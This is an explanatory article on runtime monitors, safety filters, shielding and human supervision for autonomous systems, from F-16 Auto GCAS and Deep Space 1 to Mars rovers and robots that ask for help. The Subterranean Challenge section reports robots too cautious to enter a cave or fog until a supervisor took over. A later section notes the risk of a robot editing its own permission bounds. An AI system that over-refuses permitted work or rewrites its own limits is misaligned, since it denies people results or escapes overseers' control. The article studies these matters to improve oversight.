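At 10 metres per second, with a = 5 and α = 0.5, the car gets these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
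|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 50 m | 7.5 m/s² (in practice, no restriction) |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (brake at half strength) |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (brake fully) |

A program called a safety filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the main controller proposed. If the main controller proposes at 20 metres to hold its speed, the filter brakes at half strength instead. A Simplex monitor without delay would do nothing until 10 metres and then brake fully. The barrier function intervenes earlier but more gently, and a larger α makes it behave more like Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated both methods on a vehicle heading for a wall, and the filters were slightly more conservative.

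Specialists disagree about how smooth the filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and present filters as a solution, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter as a drawback of the filters. Smoothness may depend on details such as how often the filter recalculates.

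The rule also helps when a disturbance pushes the system slightly outside the safe set. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α·h is positive and the rule requires h to rise again. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how well the method works when the system moves differently from its model.

But the car can follow this rule only if its brakes are strong enough. If the car is 9 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second, h is −1 and the rule requires braking at 5.25 metres per second squared, which is more than the car can do. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard introduction, treats such limits on a machine's power as a separate problem. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready for when the filter finds no permitted action.

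### Reachability analysis and shielding

The formulas so far assume that the car brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared. In *reachability analysis*, engineers assume only that the true value lies within a range, and calculate every state the system could end up in. If the brakes deliver between 4 and 6, a car at 10 metres per second with a half-second delay will travel between 13.3 and 17.5 metres before stopping. The monitor must intervene early enough for the car to stop short of the obstacle even in the worst case, so the switching distance grows from 15 metres to 17.5.

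Wind, slopes and other vehicles make the set of reachable states hard to calculate exactly, so programs usually calculate a simpler, larger set that contains it, such as a box. This approach is cautious, but it makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary. The calculation also has to be fast. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability as a basis for the Simplex switch. This method fits the prediction into the computing time available during operation.

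*Shielding* applies runtime assurance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a system can't train on a real street if it has to hit pedestrians to learn to avoid them. The designer can lower the reward for risky behaviour, but the system may still try it. A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. For example, a robot learning to deliver parcels faster could try different routes and speeds on the pavement while the shield blocks every attempt to roll into the road.

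The shield does not ensure that the robot learns to deliver parcels well. A robot that always trained with the shield may also never have learned to stay out of the road by itself, and this weakness may not show until the shield is removed. The designer should probably keep the shield after training.

The methods overlap, and engineers often combine them. They differ mainly in what the engineer has to supply:

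| Method | What the engineer must supply | What follows if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A backup controller, a safe end state and a model of how the backup behaves | The backup can always still succeed when it takes over |
| Control barrier function | A function h, a model of motion and the limits of the brakes and motors | The system never leaves the set where h ≥ 0 |
| Reachability analysis | A model and a range for every uncertainty | No combination within the ranges breaks a limit undetected |
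| Shielding | A safety rule and a model of what each action can lead to | The learner never carries out an action that breaks the rule |

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has used runtime assurance in US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. The pilot is the main controller. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout, and a disoriented pilot may fly a sound aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

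In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. He had noticed and understood the danger in time, but he couldn't move the student's controls. At about his third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

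#### How it chooses its moment

On the F-16, the backup manoeuvre is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre started now, and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

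A fixed manoeuvre is rarely the best possible escape, but engineers can test it thoroughly. The manoeuvre also matched what pilots had learned to do themselves, and Hobbs and colleagues credit this for much of the pilots' goodwill towards the system.

#### How the engineers kept nuisance activations low

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that pulled the aircraft up too early would disrupt their work. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system can't prevent collisions when it is off, so the engineers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

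In 1995, researchers studied how early was too early for the system to activate. Pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated its timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured timing as "time available", which is zero when a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later activation is not a nuisance. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds was equivalent to more than 1,350 feet.

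Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Lift doors need the opposite balance between false alarms and missed passengers. A false alarm reopens the doors and delays people by a few seconds, so the engineer can accept many of them to miss almost nobody.

#### The record

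In 141 hours of flight tests before the system entered service, the test team triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures as minimums when she announced a contract to fit the system to Israeli F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

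These numbers come from the manufacturer, and a count of saves doesn't give a success rate because it leaves out any crashes the system missed. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but this is also a developer's figure. The 2016 save is still strong evidence for the basic idea, because the pilot was unconscious and no human could have moved the controls in time.

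The system has an unusually favourable task, with three advantages that a car in a city lacks: the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre almost always helps.

### Monitors around learned controllers

Engineers now put the same three parts around neural networks, which they can rarely prove safe. The backup can do less than the network. If a network drives a robot through a crowd, the backup may only need to stop the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex, because a backup that matched the network's abilities would be as hard to prove safe. The switching rule is harder to reuse. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, each of the two deep-learning applications needs its own switching rule.

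A weak backup controller makes the whole system overly cautious, because the monitor has to intervene wherever that backup would fail. Jäger and colleagues address this by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and determining during operation which could succeed in the current situation. A robot that can either brake or steer away can recover from more states than one that can only brake, so its main controller gets more freedom. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. The monitor also shielded a main controller trained by *behavioural cloning*, or imitating recorded examples. These results support the design, but the tests cover only the faults that researchers think of introducing.

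*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses two regions, one inside the other. The main controller works in the inner region. If the system leaves it, a backup has to take over before the system crosses the outer edge, beyond which it is unsafe. The strip between the two edges is the safety margin, which limits the main controller's freedom because it can't operate there.

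These designs protect against bad actions, but they do little when the system has misread its surroundings. If the perception software does not detect a pedestrian, the monitor calculates a supposedly safe path through where the pedestrian is standing. A second copy of the same software hardly helps because it will probably make the same mistake. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If a tenth of the errors are shared, perhaps because both detectors learned from daytime pictures, it happens once in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times as often.

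*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours detectors that use different methods or sensor types. It applies the Simplex idea to perception rather than control, and lets the learned component and the simple one exchange information. In an earlier design, Neural Simplex, the backup passes some information to the main controller so that the monitor intervenes less often.

### How the guarantee can fail

The proofs are about mathematical models, and Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee is invalid if the real machine departs too far from its model. For the car travelling at 20 metres per second, the monitor switches at 50 metres because the model assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it hits the obstacle at 12.6 metres per second, or about 45 km/h, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

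Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the road is dry but the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the car brakes too late and hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a digital terrain database. It therefore cannot avoid a hill that the database puts in the wrong place. A faulty navigation unit could be worse, because the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, Auto GCAS checks the equipment it relies on and does not activate if any of it has failed. This leaves the pilot without protection, but the system does not cause a crash.

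Limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One experimental design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if that means leaving the permitted airspace. A single system that handles all dangers together can look for a manoeuvre that avoids them all, but it takes much more time and money to build.

The hardest problem is that a list of limits can leave something out. When a remote operator drove a Tesla into a construction barricade in Austin in January 2026, the car stayed within the company's limits on takeover speed and driving speed. Those limits reduced the force of the crash, but neither covered the car's distance from obstacles, so a monitor that enforced them perfectly would not have intervened.

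#### Wider margins and updated models

Engineers can widen the margins to allow for errors in the model and the sensors. At 20 metres per second, the car would have to brake at a measured distance of 82 metres instead of 50 to allow for both the wet road and the 5-metre sensor error. If its sensors reach only 50 metres ahead, the wider margin lowers its speed limit from 20 to 15 metres per second, even when the road is dry.

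Updating the model during operation can recover some of this speed. The car could estimate its grip from each gentle stop and assume braking at 5 on dry roads and 3 on wet ones. With the sensor margin still in place, its top safe speed on a dry road would rise to about 19 metres per second. A monitor that simulates its backup can use the new estimate straight away, whereas a precalculated safe region would need recalculating. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) cites several versions of the control barrier function that adapt to new data.

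However, an update can come too late or be wrong. A car that has not braked since the road froze has no measurement of the ice, and an estimate of grip that is too high removes the safety margin just when the car needs it. A careful designer would let the car lower its estimate at once, but raise it only after several good stops and never above the value engineers have tested.

Neither reply would have kept the Tesla away from the barricade, because the car needed a limit on how close it could get to fixed objects. A lower speed limit would have made the crash less severe, and a better model of the brakes would have made no difference. People can look for missing limits before a system goes into service, but they will probably find some only through crashes and near misses, so someone has to keep adding to the list while the system runs.

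## Letting the system replan and learn inside the limits

A supervisor who knows a system's constraint boundary knows what the system will not do, as long as the boundary holds. How much more the supervisor can predict depends on how the system adapts. It can choose among responses engineers prepared, make a new plan for the same goal, or learn. Learning changes its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation.

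The delivery robot could adapt to the scaffolding in any of these ways:

| Kind of adaptation | What the robot does | What the supervisor can still predict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a prepared response | Turns back and takes the reserve route stored for that street | Every possible response, and usually which one the robot will choose |
| Making a new plan | Searches its map for another way to the same address | The goal, the limits and the kinds of step, but not their order |
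| Learning | Avoids the street on weekday mornings after a month of late deliveries | The limits that something outside the learning software enforces |

Engineers can test all the robot's responses if it has five prepared ones, but they won't check every plan if it builds its own from ten steps with three options at each, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans. While the planning software stays the same, they can give it the same map and goal again and study how it reached its plan. After the robot has learned, the same map and goal may produce a different plan, so last month's tests are less useful for predicting this month's behaviour.

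### Commanding a spacecraft by goals

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent make and carry out its own plans on Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Spacecraft operators normally write a timed sequence of commands and check it against every known limit before sending it. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the operators, who did not know the exact conditions on board, instead specified the goals for a given period and left the individual commands to the software. Engineers had already written the operating rules into it.

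Remote Agent combined a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a fault-diagnosis program called Livingstone. They worked in a cycle:

1. A mission manager selects the goals for the next period and combines them with the executive's forecast of the spacecraft's state.
2. The planner searches for a schedule that achieves the goals within the rules. It rejects low-priority goals that do not fit.
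3. The executive breaks each activity into commands, sends them and checks the results.
4. Livingstone compares the commands with the sensor readings, works out what state each device is in and recommends a repair if one has failed.
5. If no repair works, the executive abandons the plan, tries to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requests a new plan.

*Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, gives the example of a camera that does not respond. The executive first tries a prepared response, switching the camera off and on again. If that fails, the planner looks for another way to achieve the mission's goals. If the problem is too serious for either, the software waits for help from Earth.

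During the flight, engineers simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. The original plan failed because it required the camera to be off, so the planner made a new one that left the camera on. Nobody on Earth had to write the new plan or send it to the spacecraft over a link that carried only about 1,000 bits per second.

The team also learned from the flight how hard a planner is to predict. Soon after the start, telemetry showed it searching for a plan in an order nobody had seen in ground tests. The engineers later found that the file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem from the one they expected.

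### The deadlock that testing missed

About 20 hours into the experiment, the engine was still thrusting after Remote Agent should have shut it down. The spacecraft was in no danger. The engineers collected information through low-level commands and then stopped the experiment, which they could do with a single command at any time.

Two tasks inside the executive were in *deadlock*, each waiting for a signal from the other. The first task would check whether a new signal had arrived and, if not, sleep until the next one. If a signal arrived between the check and the sleep, the task missed it. The second task would send nothing more until it received a signal from the first, so both stayed asleep. Preventing any interruption between the check and the sleep fixes the problem.

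This had never happened in thousands of similar exchanges on the ground, but that much testing can miss a rare fault. If the bad timing occurs once in 5,000 exchanges, engineers who run 3,000 have a 55% chance of never seeing it. The odds in flight may also have been different, because timing depends on what else the computer is doing.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report that the error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system testing either. Two years before the flight, however, they had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive using a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. Building that version took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more. They did not check the rest of the executive because they were trying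 out the method rather than approving the software for flight. After they had finished, a programmer wrote the code that later failed in space.

After the failure, Havelund's group tried to find the error without being told where it was, and succeeded over a weekend. It helped that they knew two processes had failed to exchange messages properly and recognised the pattern from 1997. Still, the model checker demonstrated a fault that ordinary testing had missed. The fault had nothing to do with the quality of the plans, so a designer who tests only whether a system plans well can miss faults in the ordinary software that carries out the plans.

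The project's response shows that engineers treat a new plan very differently from a change to the software. Within days, Deep Space 1's managers accepted a new six-hour scenario for the remaining tests, but they refused to install a fix for the deadlock because nobody had tested it enough. Nayak and colleagues had followed the same policy before the flight. Their review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10, because every change cast doubt on tests already done. The new scenario used software that the team had studied for months. It ran without another deadlock, and the team counted all its test objectives as achieved.

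### How far Mars rovers drive themselves

Replanning is now routine on Mars, though over a narrower range of decisions. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that NASA's Perseverance rover reached a total of 45.22 kilometres on 11 October 2026, the longest distance any vehicle has driven on another world. The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, has steered it for about 90% of that distance. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, used an earlier version for about 5% of their driving, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026).

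Perseverance photographs the ground ahead with a pair of cameras, builds a three-dimensional map and chooses the safest path towards its goal. A separate processor handles the images during the drive. Earlier rovers had to stop and calculate before each stretch, the project manager told The Tribune (*NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*). In June 2025, the rover made its longest drive in one Martian day, covering 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

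The advantage is greatest where people on Earth lack information. In 2023, Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The straight-line distance was 520 metres, but the rover drove 759 metres to get round rocks that did not appear in the orbital images. Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* cites a JPL estimate that the crossing would have taken three times as long if people had planned all of it.

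The 90% figure refers only to steering, and people still choose the destinations and usually mark waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, JPL had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, choose the waypoints for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables before sending them. There was time for these checks because the planning took place on Earth. The two successful drives show that the method can work, but they are too few to show how often it would fail.

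The team also decides how cautious the rover should be. According to Verma, the chief engineer for robotic operations at JPL, steep slopes and dense boulders led the team to reconsider its driving rules. After thousands of simulations, it raised the permitted tilt to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover to 20 centimetres. AutoNav can now choose paths that the old limits would have ruled out, without relaxing any limits itself.

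A further update lets Perseverance work out its position at the end of a drive by comparing its own pictures with orbital images. Small errors in a rover's estimate of its position add up with distance, so correcting them lets the rover drive farther before anyone on Earth has to intervene.

### Aircraft that lose contact with their commander

The Mars team can leave a stationary rover overnight while they think, but military aircraft may lose contact in the middle of a mission against enemies who are also adapting. DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed software for this situation in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). "Denied" means that an enemy may be jamming radio links and GPS.

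In 2015, most military drones needed constant control by a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by analysts. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) set a goal of one person commanding six or more drones. The aircraft would recommend actions for the whole team, and the supervisor would approve or reject them, or tell the team to collect more data.

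In a three-week test series in Arizona, up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft received objectives from a human commander, then lost communications and GPS for long periods. They shared information over any remaining links and searched for targets, including some that appeared unexpectedly, behind simulated air defences. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft kept to the intent of the commander's plan and accomplished objectives without live human direction.

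The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones in four runs. DARPA (2019) again reports success with communications offline and GPS unavailable. With CODE, the group could replan as targets and threats appeared, whereas an aircraft that lost contact without it would have gone back to its last programmed mission, a prepared response.

These accounts support the claim that a team of aircraft can keep working through a break in communication, but they don't support any particular ratio of aircraft to people, because they give no figures for the commander's workload or how often the commander had to step in. They also omit the share of targets found, the number of mistaken engagements, and any comparison with the same aircraft following the old rule. The real aircraft had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind,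 although the engineers scaled the simulated threats to match.

It would be especially useful to know how often the commander would have rejected what the aircraft did alone. While the link works, the commander approves actions beforehand. When it fails, the aircraft have to rely on earlier instructions in situations that may have arisen since. Evaluators could record each decision the aircraft made without the link and later ask a commander to approve or reject it, given the information the aircraft had at the time. If commanders rejected 1 decision in 200, they might accept a long loss of contact on a search mission but not on a strike.

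### When the robots were too cautious

Another DARPA programme, the Subterranean Challenge, provides evidence against judging autonomy by how rarely people intervene. Teams of robots, each with one human supervisor, searched unknown tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects that would indicate human presence.

Biggie and Heckman, in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a 60-minute run with four robots in the final. The software made every decision for 46 of those minutes. The supervisor intervened twice, at minutes 3 and 22, for a total of 14 minutes, which considerably enlarged the area the robots explored.

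The first time, the supervisor guided a robot through a narrow cave that the software had avoided because the robot might get stuck. The second time, they took a robot through fog because there might be a large unexplored area behind it. If each intervention occupied one robot and all four ran for the full hour, the supervisor was steering for 14 out of 240 robot-minutes, or about 6%.

Biggie and Heckman describe the gain only as significant, and a single run cannot show what the robots would have found alone. But the explanation is convincing. In the cave, the software correctly recognised the danger but, unlike the supervisor, had no good way to judge whether the search justified the risk. Biggie and Heckman conclude that such robots need better ways to assess risk by interpreting what they see, such as recognising that an obstruction is fog.

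A supervisor who waited for the robots to ask for help might never have intervened, because the robots had other places to explore and no fault to report. A designer who counted only interventions would have scored the run higher if the supervisor had left the robots alone, even though they would have searched less of the course. Designers need to consider the number of interventions together with their results.

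Perhaps the supervisor could get most of the benefit of steering a robot through the cave, with less work, by raising the risk that robot may accept for the next ten minutes and letting it find its own way. The Perseverance team does something similar when it changes the rover's tilt limit, but it has days to run simulations first.

### Why learning can break a proof

Perseverance's navigation software changes only when engineers update it, whereas a system that learns in operation also changes between updates. A runtime monitor's guarantee can still hold, because it does not depend on what the main controller does. But engineers may also have proved something about the controller or plan itself, for example that a robot always returns to its charger. That proof applies only to the version they examined, so it no longer applies once learning changes the controller or plan.

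The problem is worse when several systems depend on one another. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) gives the example of a lander and two rovers on another planet. One rover collects samples far away and hands them to the other, which carries them to the lander. Suppose engineers have proved that the second rover delivers only when the lander is ready to receive. If the lander then learns to spend longer transmitting data to Earth, its own plan may still be sensible, but the second rover may arrive when the lander cannot take the samples.

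#### Checking again after each change

Gordon proposes checking the plan again whenever the agent learns. Each plan is a *finite-state automaton*, a list of states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", with rules for moving between them. A model checker searches every state the plan can reach for one that breaks a required property. If it finds one, it produces a sequence of steps leading to it, which helps the agent choose a different change or repair the plan.

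The main obstacle is time, because an agent that has to respond to an emergency cannot wait to search every combination of states. The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Ten agents with ten states each have 10 billion.

Gordon reduces the work in two ways. The first is to prove in advance that certain kinds of learned change can never break certain kinds of property, so those properties need no new check after such a change. For example, a change that only removes options from a plan cannot break a rule of the form "never do this", since the plan already allowed every sequence of actions that remains. It could break a rule of the form "always do this eventually", because it may remove the agent's only way of doing it.

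For other changes, Gordon checks only the parts of the plan that the change could affect. In the best case, one such method was about half a billion times as fast as checking everything from scratch, but the plans had clear rules and a modest list of states. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers has no such list, so the method can't be applied to it directly. For any learning system, a careful designer would keep the last approved version running until the new one has passed.

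#### Deciding in advance what may change

The alternative is to restrict what the system may learn. Ferreira (2026) proposes this for always-present personal AI assistants in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a preprint from September. An assistant would act under a standing mandate that the person it serves can revoke, and it could adapt its help to that person only within authorised bounds. The proposal offers a way to specify such a system, but it is theoretical, and Ferreira reports no experiments to test whether one would work.

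Applied to the delivery robot, the bounds might look like this:

| What the robot might change | Permission |
|---|---|
| Preferred streets and departure times | None needed |
| Usual speed, up to 1.5 m/s | None needed, but it reports the change |
| Minimum distance from people, or the ban on entering roads | Approval first |
| This table | Approval first |

The last row matters because a robot that could edit its own permissions would have no fixed bounds. The bounds also have to apply to the total change since engineers last tested the robot. If the robot may raise its speed by 5% at a time with no overall limit, twenty permitted changes make it 2.65 times as fast.

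Limiting a learning system's parameters does not always limit its behaviour, because a tiny adjustment to a neural network can change a close decision. It is therefore safer to limit what the robot does and have the runtime monitor enforce those limits. This takes much less computing than re-verification but, like shielding, does not ensure that the robot learns to do its job well.

### Adapting to what nobody anticipated

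Engineers add adaptation to handle situations they did not foresee, but they can test it only on situations someone has thought of. The rocks at Snowdrift Peak were unexpected, but they were the kind of obstacle AutoNav was designed to avoid. The rover's success there is weak evidence of how it would handle a kind of hazard its designers never considered.

A large set of tests can easily miss such cases, as happened with Remote Agent's planner. The engineers generated variations of the planned scenarios so that every pair of parameter values occurred in at least one test. These tests found most of the 211 problems they recorded in the planner during that period. In 1999, problems outside the formal tests led to another 22 requests for changes. In most of them, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed.

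Some of the tests were based on the assumption that the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. Another problem appeared only for certain combinations of the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn. If each of these three quantities can take ten values, 100 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two, but only 100 of the 1,000 possible combinations of all three.

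Nayak and colleagues then used their knowledge of the planner to identify 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, and wrote 88 tests around them. These tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case. Such tests are better than blind variation, but they cover only the dangers that follow from the engineers' model.

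DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, tried to measure adaptation to novelty more directly. Evaluators changed a game or simulated task partway through a series of trials, without telling the developers what would change. They measured whether the software detected the change, how far its performance fell and how well it recovered. Hiding the changes makes the test fairer, since developers cannot prepare for each one. But the evaluators still have to invent the changes, and nobody knows how closely these resemble the surprises of a real street or battlefield.

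A simple calculation shows why good results on expected situations settle so little. Let u be the share of situations that nobody anticipated, f the failure rate in anticipated situations and g the failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is:

(1 − u) × f + u × g

Suppose tests show that a robot fails in 0.1% of anticipated situations, and 1% of the situations it meets are unanticipated. If it handles every unanticipated situation, its overall failure rate is about 0.1%. If it fails in all of them, the rate is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. Reducing the failure rate in anticipated situations to 0.01% would lower that worst case only to about 1.0%.

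The designer can reduce u by narrowing the operating domain, for example by keeping the robot to streets that engineers have surveyed. The designer can also make failure less harmful by having the robot stop and contact a supervisor instead of improvising, but this works only if the robot can detect that its situation is new.

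## Deciding when the system should ask for help

A request for help takes up a supervisor's time and keeps the system waiting. The system should ask when it expects acting alone to do more harm than the interruption and delay. This requires it to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and that estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where it most needs help.

### The ask-or-act calculation

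Let p be the probability that the system's chosen action is wrong, H the harm a wrong action does, and C the cost of asking and waiting. If the supervisor always answers correctly, the system should ask when:

p × H > C

In other words, it should ask when p is greater than C / H. Suppose the delivery robot at the scaffolding is about to roll down the kerb, and getting stuck would cost £200. A request costs £1 of the supervisor's time, plus 50p for each minute the robot waits. These figures are invented.

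| Supervisor | Wait | Cost of asking | Ask if the risk of getting stuck exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2 minutes | £2 | 1% |
| Busy | 14 minutes | £8 | 4% |
| Busy, with ten robots queuing behind this one | 14 minutes | £13 | 6.5% |

In the last row, the supervisor spends a minute on this request, which delays each of the other ten robots by a minute and adds £5 to the cost.

A robot that estimates its risk at 3% should therefore ask a free supervisor but go ahead if the supervisor is busy. Going ahead at that risk is acceptable only when the possible harm is modest. If the robot could cause a crash costing £1 million, it should ask at a risk of 0.0013%, even with ten robots in the queue. The robot may also have a safe alternative, such as turning back. If turning back costs £5 in lost time, it is cheaper than asking a busy supervisor, so the robot should go ahead when its risk is below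 2.5% and turn back when it is above.

Supervisors also make mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability s, asking removes only part of the risk, and the rule becomes (p − s) × H > C. If s is 1%, the threshold for asking a supervisor who isn't busy rises from 1% to 2%.

Instead of putting a price on each request, a designer can set a budget. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the designer choose the share of time steps at which a robot may call for help, and suggest lowering it at night, when fewer staff are available. They measure the burden on the supervisor as:

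burden = number of interventions × (time to switch + length of each intervention)

If an operator takes 20 seconds to switch to a robot and back and 10 seconds to correct it, ten interventions take 300 seconds, 200 of them spent switching. One long intervention can therefore be less work than several short ones.

### Signals of uncertainty and how they fail

To estimate p, engineers use several signals, and each can miss a serious error.

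**Model confidence** is the probability a model assigns to its own choice. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put a block into the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all the candidate movements end at the right-hand hole, a language model checking them assigns a high probability to that hole without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed.

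A system can use **disagreement among models** trained on different samples of the same data to decide when to ask for help. This fails when the models have all learned the same mistake. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to carry a cup to one place, then changed the simulated expert's preference to another. The models' range of likely actions then never included the expert's action, yet the expert intervened at only about 30% of steps. Models can also disagree about harmless details, such as which of two good grips to use. In a real block-insertion task, Yuan and colleagues found that a robot relying on disagreement needed human control for 26% of steps, compared with 5% under their own method.

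**Distance from the training data** shows how unusual a situation looks, but a familiar situation can still be difficult. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving a fork close to someone's mouth, where a small error matters even if the robot has done it many times. They therefore combine novelty with a second signal, a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task.

A robot can detect trouble from **failed predictions**, when the camera image differs from what its model predicted. The alarm may come too late, since something has to go wrong first, or not at all, for example if the robot delivers a parcel smoothly to the wrong house. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its alarm threshold using only normal runs, which limits the rate of false alarms but not of missed failures.

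In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on a simulated robot arm. Whenever the arm requested help, a separately trained program supplied the expert's action.

| How the robot chose when to ask | Steps at which it asked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
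| Distance from stored camera images | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| Uncertainty in its own action probabilities | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| Learned estimate of its error | 49.0% | 72.0% |

The last method trains a small predictor to estimate how far the robot's action is from the expert's. The method gained 9 percentage points, while requesting the same amount of help at random gained less than 3. But the robot asked for help at almost half its steps, which would leave a human supervisor little time for any other robot.

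Making a robot ask for help more readily does little about confident errors. If the robot is 99% sure of a wrong action, then to catch the error it must ask whenever it is 99% sure or less. It would then also ask about many actions that are right.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

When two models each report 70% confidence, one may usually be right and the other usually wrong. *Conformal prediction* makes such numbers interpretable by comparing them with cases where people know the right answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a method called KnowNo, for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. One instruction is to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

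KnowNo works in five steps:

1. **Collect calibration cases.** People gather typical situations and mark the correct action in each.
2. **List the options.** A language model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
3. **Score each case.** The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action, so a high score means the model did badly.
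4. **Take the quantile.** With n cases and a permitted error rate ε, the software sorts the scores and picks the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
5. **Act or ask.** In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 400 cases and a permitted error of 15%, k is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341. If the 341st smallest score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks for help. When it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot uses it without asking.

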